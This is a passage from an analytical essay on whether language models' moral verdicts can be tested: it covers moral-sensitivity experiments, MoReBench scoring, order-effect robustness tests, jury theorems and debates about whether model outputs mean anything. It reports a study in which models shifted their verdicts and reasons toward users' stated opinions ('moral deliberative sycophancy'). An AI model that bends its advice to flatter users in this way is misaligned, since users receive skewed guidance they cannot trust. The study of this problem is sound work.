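Snoswell and colleagues object mainly that researchers usually write cases that reduce a situation to a few sentences, nearly all of which matter morally. They compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the remaining 1%. A friend who hears about the wedding over dinner has to pick the ex-husband's history out of an hour of talk about flights, dresses and the seating plan. Snoswell and colleagues call the ability to pick out morally relevant details *moral sensitivity*. By their count, only one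 of the 69 papers made a model find these details in a raw stream of information.

Snoswell and colleagues would test whether a model is reasonable instead of searching for correct verdicts. A reasonable adviser reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike, and makes understandable mistakes. People expect roughly the same of one another when they disagree about morals. This test requires less agreement about answers, but somebody still has to say where the acceptable range ends.

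### Relevant facts among irrelevant ones

Kilov and colleagues tested moral sensitivity directly. In their first experiment, they gave 12 short cases from published datasets to six models and 22 members of the public, and kept the best human answer to each case. Each answer had to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and list any further information that would help. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one on each of these five points.

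The second experiment used 12 new cases, which the models could not have seen in training. The researchers removed morally loaded words and surrounded the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. They also added answers from professional moral philosophers, and 586 people compared the results.

Kilov and colleagues analysed the choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor $i$ a strength $\beta_i$ such that

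$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

They set the public's strength at 0, so GPT-4o's strength of 0.33 for identifying relevant features in the first experiment means its answer would beat the public's about 58% of the time. The table converts their other significant results for that question in the same way.

| Model | Chance of beating the public's answer, published cases | Chance of beating the public's answer, new cases |
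|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no significant difference |
| OpenAI o1 | 56% | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

On the published cases, no model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five points. On the new cases, three of the six models did worse at identifying what mattered, and two of those also did worse at weighing it. Kilov and colleagues conclude that standard tests may substantially overestimate models' moral reasoning.

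The reversal is real but smaller than it sounds. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did worst, would win about two comparisons in five. The models were also no worse than the public at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. And the two sets of cases differ in several ways, so it isn't clear how much of the drop is due to the irrelevant details and how much to the cases being new to the models.

The assessors rated the philosophers' answers no higher than the public's, which is harder to explain. Perhaps moral philosophers have no special skill with everyday cases, or perhaps they do and the assessors couldn't recognise it. If the assessors couldn't, their low opinion of Claude's answers is also weaker evidence that those answers were poor.

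Lazar, who worked on both experiments, now thinks that 12 cases were too few. He describes a larger follow-up in which his group generated more than 4,000 cases and kept 1,000. They asked newer models to list the relevant features of each, then asked again after adding irrelevant details, a surrounding chat transcript or other distractions. The two lists largely agreed, and Lazar says that the models "see right through the noise", though a very small model with half a billion parameters did not.

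This is good evidence that irrelevant detail no longer confuses strong models much, at least in writing. But the test compared a model's answer to the plain case with its own answer to the cluttered one, so a model that missed the same important fact both times would still score well. Lazar grants that the test may be too blunt to separate good models from very good ones.

Even when a model picks out the relevant features, other things may affect its verdict. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites work by Shaw and colleagues from the same year, in which incidental emotional material shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. Similarly, a person in a bad mood can list every relevant fact about a colleague's mistake and still judge it more harshly than she would have the day before.

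### Scoring the reasoning

Chiu, Lee and colleagues built *MoReBench* (2025) to score how a model reasons about a dilemma, regardless of what it concludes. In about three-fifths of its 1,000 scenarios, a person asks for advice, such as whether to force down an unappetising meal that a friend cooked as a kindness. In the rest, an AI agent has to decide for itself, for example whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

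For these scenarios, 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning, at least 20 per scenario. The criteria cover identifying what is at stake, weighing it, reasoning clearly, and giving useful and harmless help. Each has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically harmful). Another model, GPT-oss-120b, judges which criteria the response meets.

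The score is in effect the share of the total weight that the response gets right, counting an avoided fault as right. If there were only three criteria, a response that met one worth +3, missed one worth +2 and avoided one worth −3 would get 6 points out of 8, or 75%.

To check that the criteria didn't favour one side of a dilemma, the researchers had experts write good analyses of 30 cases, and had other experts argue well for the opposite conclusions. The two sets' average scores, 0.53 and 0.55, did not differ significantly. So it seems possible to score reasoning without first agreeing on the verdict.

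Strong models scored roughly 60–75%, which many readers took as a poor result. Models also did better with some moral theories than with others, and their scores in mathematics and science didn't predict their scores here. But 70% is hard to interpret without knowing what a person would score. The closest comparison is with the experts' own analyses. If their averages are on the same scale as the models' scores, good work by professionals scored only a little over half, which is lower than the models. The formula printed in the paper could instead give a scale from −1 to 1, on which 0.53 would correspond to about 77%. The experts also wrote only about 500 words.

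Zhu and Lazar argue that the low scores were mostly due to the test. The philosophers had written lists of criteria, while the models had written free-form answers that the researchers marked against those lists. A sensible answer to someone with a problem leaves a lot out, so Zhu and Lazar had models write lists of criteria too, and measured how much of the philosophers' lists the models' lists covered on 100 cases.

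| Model | Free-form answer, scored against the philosophers' criteria | Model's own list of criteria, scored the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4% | 83.1% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 85.7% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

They also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's own rule that a criterion should describe what most good responses would include. Some combined several demands. After GPT-5.4 rewrote these criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the changes, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

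Zhu and Lazar have a strong case that the original scores don't show weak moral reasoning, but their evidence that the models reason well is less convincing. A more general criterion is usually easier to meet, so higher scores were to be expected. On the revised test, Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 at 84.2%. Zhu and Lazar infer that small models already contain most of the knowledge the test requires, but the revised test may instead reward remarks that would fit almost any dilemma.

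Zhu and Lazar's comparison of what each side left out gives some support to this second explanation. In 100 cases, they counted 5,748 considerations that appeared only in the models' lists and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers' lists. But almost half of the models' extra items were about practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way or connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. The philosophers listed more of the specific consequences, such as what a decision would do to someone's career. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that one could dispute whether advice on how to reason counts as a moral consideration.

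Neither version of the test deals with the facsimile problem. A model that writes an excellent case for going to the wedding might have written an equally excellent case for staying away if it had started from that conclusion. Researchers can't detect this by marking one answer, however carefully, so they have to change something and ask again.

### A robustness test worked through

*Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) did this with 200 dilemmas from *MoReBench*. In one of them, the user is buying supplies for a charity event on a small budget. A dollar store has everything she needs, but its goods come from sweatshops. One consideration favours buying there (the event can go ahead) and one counts against it (her money supports bad working conditions).

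Suppose she describes the case, gives the charity event as the reason for buying and lets the model reply. She then mentions the sweatshops, lets it reply again, and asks, "So what do I do?" The model tells her not to buy. In a separate conversation she uses the same sentences but mentions the sweatshops before the charity event, and the model tells her to buy.

By the time she asks for a decision, the model has the same facts and the same two reasons in both conversations. Leaving aside random variation, the difference between the verdicts therefore comes from the order, which has no bearing on whether she should buy the goods. Tennant and colleagues compare this with a calculator that gives 4 for 3 + 1 and 5 for 1 + 3. You can tell that something is wrong with it without looking inside it or even knowing the right answer.

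The comparison is a bit too strict. A sum has one answer, but in a dilemma this close, both buying and not buying may be acceptable. If so, neither piece of advice is necessarily bad, and a person who found the reasons evenly balanced might also change their answer from one day to the next. But a competent adviser shouldn't firmly say "buy them" in one conversation and "don't" in the other. She should say both times that it's close. So a large swing is a worse sign than a small one, even though both count as a changed verdict.

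An unchanged verdict is not enough to show competence, because a program that always printed "it depends" would also pass this test. Testers therefore need to make a relevant change as well. If the user adds that a shop next door sells fairly made supplies at the same price, the advice should shift towards not buying from the dollar store. A model passes only if its advice shifts in that case and stays the same when she swaps the order or mentions the weather.

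### What the robustness tests found

Tennant and colleagues ran 48,000 simulated conversations, with 60 versions of each dilemma for each of four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. Another model rated each piece of advice from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it"). Its ratings exactly matched those of human raters 86% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 94% of the time.

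No model passed every criterion, though each passed some:

- Irrelevant remarks, such as talk about the weather, made no difference to any model's verdict.
- New relevant considerations moved the verdict in the right direction, by up to 0.66 points in everyday dilemmas.
- Reversing the order of the two reasons turned a recommendation for the action into one against it, or the reverse, in 13–22% of cases, depending on the model.
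- Giving the two reasons in separate messages instead of one did the same in 10–24% of cases.
- When users said at the start what they thought they should do, the Gemini and GPT models moved towards that view by 0.04 to 0.13 points on average. Claude showed no significant shift.

Some of the reversals may be due to chance, because models can give different answers to an identical conversation, and the researchers could afford only one run of each. But chance would cause reversals equally in both directions, and the models tended to favour whichever reason came last. This tendency was significant only when the reasons came in separate messages. All four models now have successors, which may do better or worse.

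The user's opinion seems to have a small effect on average, but in single cases it moved the verdict by as much as 1.5 points on the two-point scale. Tennant and colleagues call this *moral deliberative sycophancy*, because the models adjusted their reasons along with their verdicts. They also found more language that seemed meant to give users a clear conscience. A user's opinion may sometimes be relevant, though. Whether the woman wants to go to the wedding is part of what makes that case hard, while a shopper's wish to buy cheap supplies adds no new information about sweatshops.

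Claude's results show why a score for steadiness is hard to interpret. Claude resisted users' opinions best, but it also responded least to new relevant reasons, especially reasons in favour of an action in dilemmas faced by AI agents. That could be firmness or stubbornness. In one sample conversation, a holidaymaker asks whether to expose a resort that exploits local people, then adds that armed guards search everyone who leaves. Claude advises memorising the details, leaving safely and reporting the resort from home. This seems a sensible response to the new fact, but it hardly counts as a change on a scale that runs from "don't" to "do".

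The same conversation raises a doubt about the models' success with relevant considerations. The message about the guards ends by suggesting that the only rational choice is to drop the idea. A model that changed its verdict after reading it might have been responding to the danger or only to the pressure. Researchers could separate the two by stating the new fact without the argument.

Lazar describes another way to test whether verdicts respond to relevant changes. His group took 100 statements and wrote seven versions of each, differing only in how much was at stake (to invent an example, saving 10 people, saving 20, and so on). They then made models choose between each version and 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. If a model prefers saving 10 people to some alternative, it should prefer saving 20 to that alternative at least as often. A model without the later stages of training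 scored 10% on the group's measure of coherence, while the best models scored between 70% and 80%, which was lower than Lazar expected. He suspects that training gives models settled views on familiar subjects that may not extend to unfamiliar ones, but his group hadn't yet tested this.

People aren't very robust either. In 2012 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman found that the order in which professional philosophers read moral puzzles affected their judgements about them, much as it did for everyone else. If order effects ruled out moral competence, perhaps nobody would have it. Lazar considers the complaint that researchers hold machines to a higher standard, and answers that other people and institutions keep human inconsistency in check, and that human limits needn't be the goal for machines anyway. A popular chatbot that is too easily swayed by the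 last thing it was told also misleads far more people than a human adviser with the same weakness, and misleads them all in the same way.

### Whether performance could ever show a judgement

A critic can accept all these results and still deny that even a model that passed every test would be judging anything. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length and looks up the next one. It would converse as well as an intelligent person, but Block thought it would have no more intelligence than a jukebox. If he was right, good answers alone don't prove that a system is thinking, however many it gives.

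Block's machine is a good counterexample to the idea that judging consists in giving the right answers. It is a weaker objection to tests of competence, because nobody could build it. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are $1000^{100} = 10^{300}$ strings of 100 words, and the observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms. Even if only a tiny fraction of those strings describe a moral case, no computer could store a verdict for each. So if a model handles thousands of new cases well, and its verdicts change when and only when something relevant changes, some process inside it must be using the relevant features. Véliz could accept this and still say that judgement requires feeling.

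Defenders reply that by this standard nobody could show that other people make moral judgements, because people can observe only what others say and do. In 1950, Alan Turing made a similar point about thinking when he remarked that people usually adopt the polite convention that everyone thinks. Moore and Gottlieb's slides include a similar question from a student, who asks whether anyone could prove moral competence in humans under the standard set for language models.

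The reply works against a critic who demands proof, since nobody has proof about their neighbours either, but it doesn't show that the evidence is equally good in both cases. People can judge a neighbour by more than her answers because she has a similar brain and shares their evolutionary history, as Gudmunsen points out about consciousness. She also didn't learn to talk about right and wrong by predicting the next word in other people's moral arguments. Imitation is therefore a much more plausible explanation of a chatbot's good answer than of hers.

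That difference can shrink. Each new adversarial test that a model passes makes imitation a worse explanation of its answers. May doesn't think that current systems are morally competent but says that future ones might be. As the results improve, critics who doubt only that models respond to moral reasons should become less sceptical, but those who think that judging requires feeling have no reason to, because none of these tests measures whether a model feels anything.

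## Whether there is a correct answer for a verdict to match

Talat and colleagues argue that averaging moral judgements is a category error because it treats morality as if it had a single answer that anyone could check. They contrast morality with a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth in 1906, where people guessed how much an ox would weigh after it was slaughtered and dressed. The average guess was very close to the true weight, because there was a correct answer and the guesses that were too high largely cancelled those that were too low.

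Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, gave the middle guess as 1,207 lb and the ox's true weight as 1,198 lb. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's papers and found copying errors in both figures. The middle guess was 1,208 lb and the ox weighed 1,197 lb. The mean of all 787 legible guesses was also 1,197 lb, so the crowd did even better than Galton realised. Individuals did much worse, with about half guessing below 1,162 lb or above 1,236 lb.

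For the crowd to guess well, the ox had to have a definite weight, and the errors in the guesses had to balance out. Galton thought the guesses were "unbiassed by passion", since people were competing for a prize and some were butchers and farmers. Anyone knows the crowd did well only because the organisers could weigh the carcass. Moral opinion might differ from ox-guessing in any of these three respects, but only the first is about whether there is a truth at all.

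### No truth, or no agreed way to find it

When people can't settle a moral question, it may have an answer they can't discover, or it may have no answer at all. Nobody will ever know exactly how many people were in Pompeii when Vesuvius erupted, although there was an exact number. But even somebody who knew everything couldn't say exactly how many people it takes to make a crowd, because no such number exists. Talat and colleagues say that morality lacks a "single empirically verifiable answer", which would be true in either case. A question may still have an answer that observation can't verify, since mathematicians don't verify theorems by observation either.

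Snoswell and colleagues also move between the two claims, writing in one place that there is often no single correct moral answer and in another that people lack access to the moral truth. Their main evidence is that reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral problems. This is decent evidence that people have no agreed way of finding the answer, but much weaker evidence that there isn't one. Historians can disagree for centuries about whether somebody poisoned a king, even though that question has an answer. But historians roughly agree on what would settle it, such as a confession or traces of arsenic, while people who disagree about morals often don't agree on what would settle their question.

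If there is no moral truth, no test can show that a machine's verdicts are correct, but the same is true of a friend's moral advice, so this is no special objection to machines. If there is a moral truth but no agreed way to find it, a machine's verdict may be correct without anyone being able to certify it. The epistemological objection requires only that there is no agreed way to find moral truth. Critics who also deny that there is any such truth have more to prove and gain little from it. They also make it harder to explain what is mistaken about a prejudiced verdict.

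### The argument that no benchmark can measure ethics

LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, argue that nobody can build a test that measures whether an AI system is ethical. A benchmark is a dataset plus a way of scoring performance on it, such as a collection of labelled photographs and the percentage that a program labels correctly. Their argument goes roughly like this:

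1. To measure whether a system's decisions are ethical, a benchmark needs the morally correct answer to each of its questions.
2. The answers in existing datasets are people's opinions, which are only a stand-in for correct answers.
3. Anyone who treats them as more than that assumes that there are moral facts and that people have access to them.
4. Philosophers dispute this assumption, so AI researchers aren't entitled to take it for granted.
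5. If it is false, there is nothing for a benchmark to measure against.
6. If it is true, a benchmark still can't cover the endless variety of situations that a system may meet.
7. So no benchmark can measure whether a system is ethical.

Their main example is the Moral Machine experiment, an online game that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Players preferred to save more people over fewer, humans over pets, and the young over the old. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, notes that one of the researchers described the project as purely descriptive, yet a month after publishing it, three of them proposed using the data to automate such decisions by a kind of vote. The nearly 40 million answers collected by the time the results appeared can measure the players' opinions precisely, but that precision doesn't make those opinions a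 better guide to what the car should do.

LaCroix and Luccioni also worry that a manufacturer whose car matched the players' answers better than a rival's could advertise it as the more ethical car. The manufacturer would also have a commercial reason to prefer a different standard, since few people want to buy a car that might sacrifice them to save five pedestrians.

#### Dilemmas as test questions

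Crash scenarios like these come from the trolley problem. In one version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a switch that diverts it towards one person. In another, the only way to save the five is to push somebody off a footbridge into its path. Most people would pull the switch but not push. A simple utilitarian would do both, because one death is better than five. A Kantian would at least refuse to push, because pushing uses a person merely as a means. Philippa Foot introduced the problem while writing about abortion. The trolley story let her readers think about causing a foreseen death without bringing in their existing opinions about abortion.

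LaCroix concludes that using dilemmas as test questions is a category mistake. Philosophers use dilemmas to find out where theories and intuitions conflict, and LaCroix and Luccioni add that dilemmas are designed to have no right answer. That claim is too strong. A case can be designed to divide utilitarians from Kantians even if one side is right about it, and many philosophers have argued that pushing the man off the footbridge is wrong. Still, anyone who marks a system's answers must first decide which side is right, and that is enough to make a dilemma a poor test question.

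*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) holds instead that dilemmas offer a "neutral" and "objective" way to test an ethical machine, and predicts that engineers will keep using them until someone proposes another objective test. Engineers do need some way to test what they build, but a lack of alternatives doesn't make dilemmas neutral, because whoever decides which answers are correct takes a position on the moral question.

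Not every moral test relies on dilemmas, though. According to *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), the MoralChoice dataset measures models' certainty in cases of low and high ambiguity. A tester could use such a division to grade verdicts only in the clear cases, and check that the model doesn't sound overconfident in the ambiguous ones. The objection to dilemmas doesn't apply to the clear cases, so the argument against testing those rests on its claims about moral facts and the variety of situations.

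#### Whether the argument shows that measurement is impossible

The weakest part of the objection is the step from saying that the existence of moral facts is disputed to saying that measuring them is impossible. If philosophers disagree about whether there are moral facts, a researcher shouldn't announce that a benchmark measures them. But the disagreement doesn't show that the benchmark fails to measure them, because the researcher's assumption that they exist might be true.

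LaCroix and Luccioni consider the reply that a test can have right answers even if its subject doesn't exist. For example, a program can learn to tell pictures of unicorns from pictures of horses and zebras, though there are no unicorns. They answer that the pictures are real and people largely agree about what counts as a unicorn, whereas data about moral opinions would be accurate only as data about opinions. This is a good answer if the goal is to measure moral facts. But it suggests that a benchmark could work where people agree, and people agree about the cruelty of torturing a cat for fun roughly as much as they agree about what counts as a unicorn. A benchmark of such cases would measure whether a system applies the shared idea of cruelty correctly, even if there are no moral facts.

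The objection that moral situations vary endlessly applies to almost any test. A driving examiner, for example, sees a learner for less than an hour and can't cover every road. LaCroix and Luccioni reply that mistakes matter more in ethics than in chess, where the worst outcome is a lost game. The higher stakes are a reason not to certify a system as ethical because it passed a test, but a failure can still be informative. Delphi classed torturing a cat as acceptable if nobody saw it, and that answer was enough to show a fault in the system without a complete list of moral situations.

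LaCroix and Luccioni propose that researchers stop asking whether a system is ethical and ask instead how well it matches a set of values, and whose values they are. This would make claims about systems more honest, because a company that might have written "ethical" would have to write "matches the preferences of our US customers". But a system could get a perfect score by matching the values of a town that lets husbands open their wives' letters. Someone would still have to ask whether the town's values were any good, and the proposal sets that question aside.

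### What a verdict means on each view of morality

Whether there is a correct answer for a verdict to match depends on which theory of morality is true. The table compares four theories, using the verdict "It's wrong to read your partner's messages" as an example.

| View | What the verdict could be evidence of | What would count as an error | Whether eliciting verdicts makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
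| Realism | That reading them is wrong, if the system's verdicts tend to follow the moral facts | Calling it wrong when it isn't, whatever anyone thinks | Yes, if there are grounds to trust the system |
| Relativism | What a particular group's convictions or practices imply | Getting that group's standards wrong, or using another group's | Yes, if the user knows which group |
| Constructivism | What people would agree to under suitable conditions | A verdict that they wouldn't agree to under those conditions, however popular it is now | Yes, if the system can work out what they would agree to |
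| Expressivism | The attitudes of the people whose text or labels trained the system, or its own if it has any | Misreporting those attitudes; any other charge of error expresses the critic's own attitude | Yes as a survey; as advice, only if the user has reason to take the attitudes seriously |

Eliciting verdicts can be useful under all four theories, but for different purposes. Error theorists are the most pessimistic, since they think "it's wrong" is never true, but even they could use a system to find out what follows from a moral code they regard as a useful fiction.

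Relativism raises the problem of choosing which group's standards apply. The woman who may skip her brother's wedding belongs to a family, perhaps a church, and a country, whose standards may differ. On this view, a verdict based on the opinions of American crowdworkers is correct for her only if their standards apply to her.

For a constructivist, a poll of actual opinions is useful only to the extent that people already think as they would under the right conditions. Snooping on a partner, for example, may be wrong because people would forbid it if they didn't know which partner they would be. In that case, the opinions of people who do know, and who are currently suspicious of their partners, may be a poor guide to whether it is wrong.

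### What averaging can and can't do

Suppose that some moral questions do have correct answers. Pooling people's judgements might then work for morality as it did for the ox. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about this, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. Suppose that an odd number $n$ of judges vote on a question with two possible answers. Each is right with the same probability $p$, and whether one judge is right has no bearing on whether the others are. The chance that the majority is right is

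$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the chance that exactly $k$ judges are right, and the sum covers every way of getting a correct majority. If $p$ is greater than one half, $P_n$ rises towards 1 as the group grows. When each judge is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98% of the time. When each judge is right 40% of the time, those figures fall to about 25% and 2%.

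The theorem can't show that there are moral truths, because it assumes that one alternative is correct. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this its main metaphysical assumption in a handbook chapter, also called *Jury Theorems*. The assumption doesn't require moral realism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, facts that a society has constructed would also satisfy it, provided that the society constructed them before the vote. This condition matters if, as Talat and colleagues think, people continually make and remake norms through debate. In that case, a poll taken during a debate can't reveal its outcome, because there is no outcome yet.

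If there is a correct answer, pooling opinions can bring people closer to it, so the ox comparison isn't always a mistake. But it is hard to know whether the judges are better or worse than chance. If about 60% of a large group call an act wrong, the act may be wrong and each judge right 60% of the time, or it may be fine and each judge right 40% of the time. The votes would look the same in both cases, whereas weighing the ox showed how accurate the guesses were.

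#### What shared prejudice does to the theorem

Suppose a prejudice affects a quarter of the questions, so that each annotator is right 30% of the time on those and 70% of the time on the rest. Each is still right 60% of the time overall, as in Condorcet's example. The table compares the chance that the majority is right with and without the prejudice.

| Number of annotators | No shared prejudice, each right 60% of the time | Unaffected questions | Questions affected by the prejudice | All questions, with the prejudice |
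|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70% | 30% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 92% | 8% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 75% |

Adding annotators raises the overall score, but never above 75%. It lowers the score on the affected questions, because a single annotator is right about three times in ten and a majority of 101 is almost never right. A developer who looked only at the overall score would think the extra labels had helped. The developer also couldn't tell from the labels which questions the prejudice affected, since annotators split about 70 to 30 on affected and unaffected questions alike.

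Soon after Condorcet, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace warned in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* that if the truth contradicts established prejudices, so that each voter will probably err, the majority will probably be wrong, and that this risk grows with the size of the assembly.

Shared prejudice breaks Condorcet's assumption of independence. Each annotator in the example is still right 60% of the time overall, but when one is wrong about a question, it is more likely that the prejudice affects that question and that the others are wrong too. This happens even if the annotators never meet, because they grew up with the same stories, words and assumptions. Considering the affected questions separately, as the table does, can restore independence, but on those questions the annotators are worse than chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a general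 tension in jury theorems: the more shared influences one takes into account to make independence plausible, the harder it is to believe that people are competent in every resulting group of cases.

A hundred more annotators from the same town would share its prejudice, while a smaller number from places without that prejudice could correct some of the errors. So diverse annotators may be an advantage if there is a truth to find, although Talat and colleagues think diversity is harmful in data from which someone wants to derive a norm. Diversity wouldn't help with a prejudice that nearly everyone shares.

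Discussion may help more. If it raised the accuracy of each of eleven judges from 40% to 80%, and their remaining errors were independent, the majority's chance of being right would rise from 25% to about 99%. Discussion can also spread one confident person's mistake to the rest, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that it usually improves judgement. Here the theorem supports Talat and colleagues' emphasis on debate, and counts against pooling the answers of crowdworkers who work alone labelling one-line descriptions.

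Some jury theorems allow the correct answer to differ from person to person. If the right choice for a group is whatever is right for most of its members, majority voting can find it under similar assumptions. This might suit a relativist who thinks each person has their own moral standard. It is less useful to a woman asking about one wedding, because what is right for most people may not be right for her.

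### Scoring verdicts without an answer key

Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by not asking whether verdicts are correct. *MoReBench* scores a model's reasoning, and Snoswell and colleagues would check whether verdicts are reasonable and consistent. They argue that people in a society with many moral views have to cooperate without first agreeing on the truth, and that cooperation is easier with somebody whose judgements are predictable and within acceptable bounds. Few studies measure both properties. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues reviewed, 28 measured consistency and only 10 measured whether verdicts were reasonable.

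If each case has one right answer, a model's contradictions show the minimum number of verdicts it got wrong. Suppose that a model judges 100 cases twice, with the facts in a different order each time, and contradicts itself in 20 of them. At least 20 of the 200 verdicts are wrong, and we can conclude this without knowing which ones. The true number could be much higher, because even a model that never contradicts itself could be wrong every time.

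Suppose one adviser counts everyone's suffering equally and another ignores the suffering of foreigners. Both can apply their principle to every case without contradiction, so they would score equally well for consistency even though they will disagree about famine relief, asylum and the arms trade.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) uses an algorithm that chooses labels for moral cases by how well they fit together according to the model, without human supervision. These labels matched the answers in the Norm Bank and ETHICS datasets better than the verdicts of the base models and chatbots used for comparison, and training on them worked at least as well as training on human labels. These results don't show that coherence leads to moral truth. The models had learnt from human writing, so the most coherent set of labels may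 just be a tidier version of human opinion, and the paper measures success by agreement with human answers.

Making a model more decisive doesn't make it steadier, either. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that training models on moral arguments they themselves had rewarded made them decisive but pliable. Users may reasonably assume that a model will stand by a firm answer when given a counterargument, but these models might not.

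Unlike a consistency score, a reasonableness score can rule out the adviser who ignores foreigners, but only once somebody has made the moral claim that ignoring them is unacceptable. Snoswell and colleagues allow for such claims when they say that ground truth is out of reach except in extreme cases.

The remaining risk is that the whole range of accepted opinion is mistaken. An eighteenth-century magistrate who defended slavery could have treated like cases alike, given reasons that his colleagues found adequate, and stayed within the range of opinion they accepted, so they would have judged him reasonable. Today most people regard buying meat from factory farms as acceptable. If they are badly wrong, a model that outputs the same verdict could still receive the highest score for reasonableness.

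## Whether a model's moral words mean or assert anything

Anyone who calls a model's moral verdict reasonable or mistaken assumes that it makes a claim. Some philosophers deny that a language model's output means anything, and others accept that the words have a meaning but deny that the model puts them forward as true. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she will skip her brother's wedding without telling him beforehand, and it outputs "That would be wrong." One can ask whether this sentence means anything, whether the chatbot asserts it, and whether the chatbot believes it.

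With people, meaning, assertion and belief often occur separately. An actor who says "That would be wrong" on stage utters a meaningful sentence without asserting it, and a liar asserts it without believing it. Someone else may believe it for years without telling anyone. So a chatbot's words may have a meaning even if the chatbot can't assert anything, and it may not believe them even if they have one.

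### Whether the words mean anything

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that no system can learn what words mean from text alone. They called the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, its *form*, and they treated meaning as a relation:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Here $E$ is the set of expressions in a language and $I$ is the set of things speakers may intend to communicate. $M$ contains the pair $(e, i)$ whenever a speaker can use $e$ to convey $i$. Speakers mostly intend to communicate something about the world outside language, such as that a window is open. According to Bender and Koller, a model can't work out these intentions from its training text, because the text contains only the expressions.

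Bender and Koller illustrated this with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands. It learns the patterns in their messages well enough to replace one of them in small talk. Then a bear attacks the other, who asks how to fight it off with some sticks, and the octopus has nothing useful to send. This part of the story is out of date, because current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. But Bender and Koller could reply that the reader of the advice supplies its meaning.

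Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue from two premises:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has suitable intentions and beliefs about what it means.
2. Language models have no such intentions or beliefs.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a woman called Sita who says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she sees something there and takes it for the animal. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, and they assume she means that kind of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to agree that what Sita said is false. If so, her intention settles what she said, even though nobody understood her that way. They think the point applies to every word, since any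 string of letters could have meant something else. For example, "boot" means footwear in Canada but can also mean part of a car in Britain, and the speaker's intention determines which variety of English she is speaking.

These examples show that intentions help determine which meaning a sentence has. It doesn't obviously follow that a sentence with no intention behind it has no meaning. One might equally say that, without an intention, "A bat is stuck in the window" has two meanings and nothing determines which one applies.

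The second premise is also open to doubt. Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't require Sita to think consciously about meaning, only that her concept of the flying animal explains why she says "bat". They think a model has nothing similar, partly because it turns "bat" into the same list of numbers, called a vector, whichever meaning the writer had in mind. But this is true only of the vector the model starts with. As Millière and Buckner explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), each layer then adjusts the vector based on the surrounding words. A model can therefore represent "bat" differently in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket.

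Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that if models have any implicit intentions, these are to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), because that is what training rewards. Millière and Buckner call this kind of inference the *redescription fallacy*, the mistake of treating a system's training objective as a full description of what the system does.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also reply that one could interpret any set of vectors in endlessly many ways. That seems right, but one could say the same of patterns of firing neurons. If human brain states have definite meanings, something must rule out the other interpretations, and it is hard to say what without appealing to people's contact with the world. The argument then depends, like Bender and Koller's, on whether text can connect a model to the world.

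#### Whether words keep their public meaning

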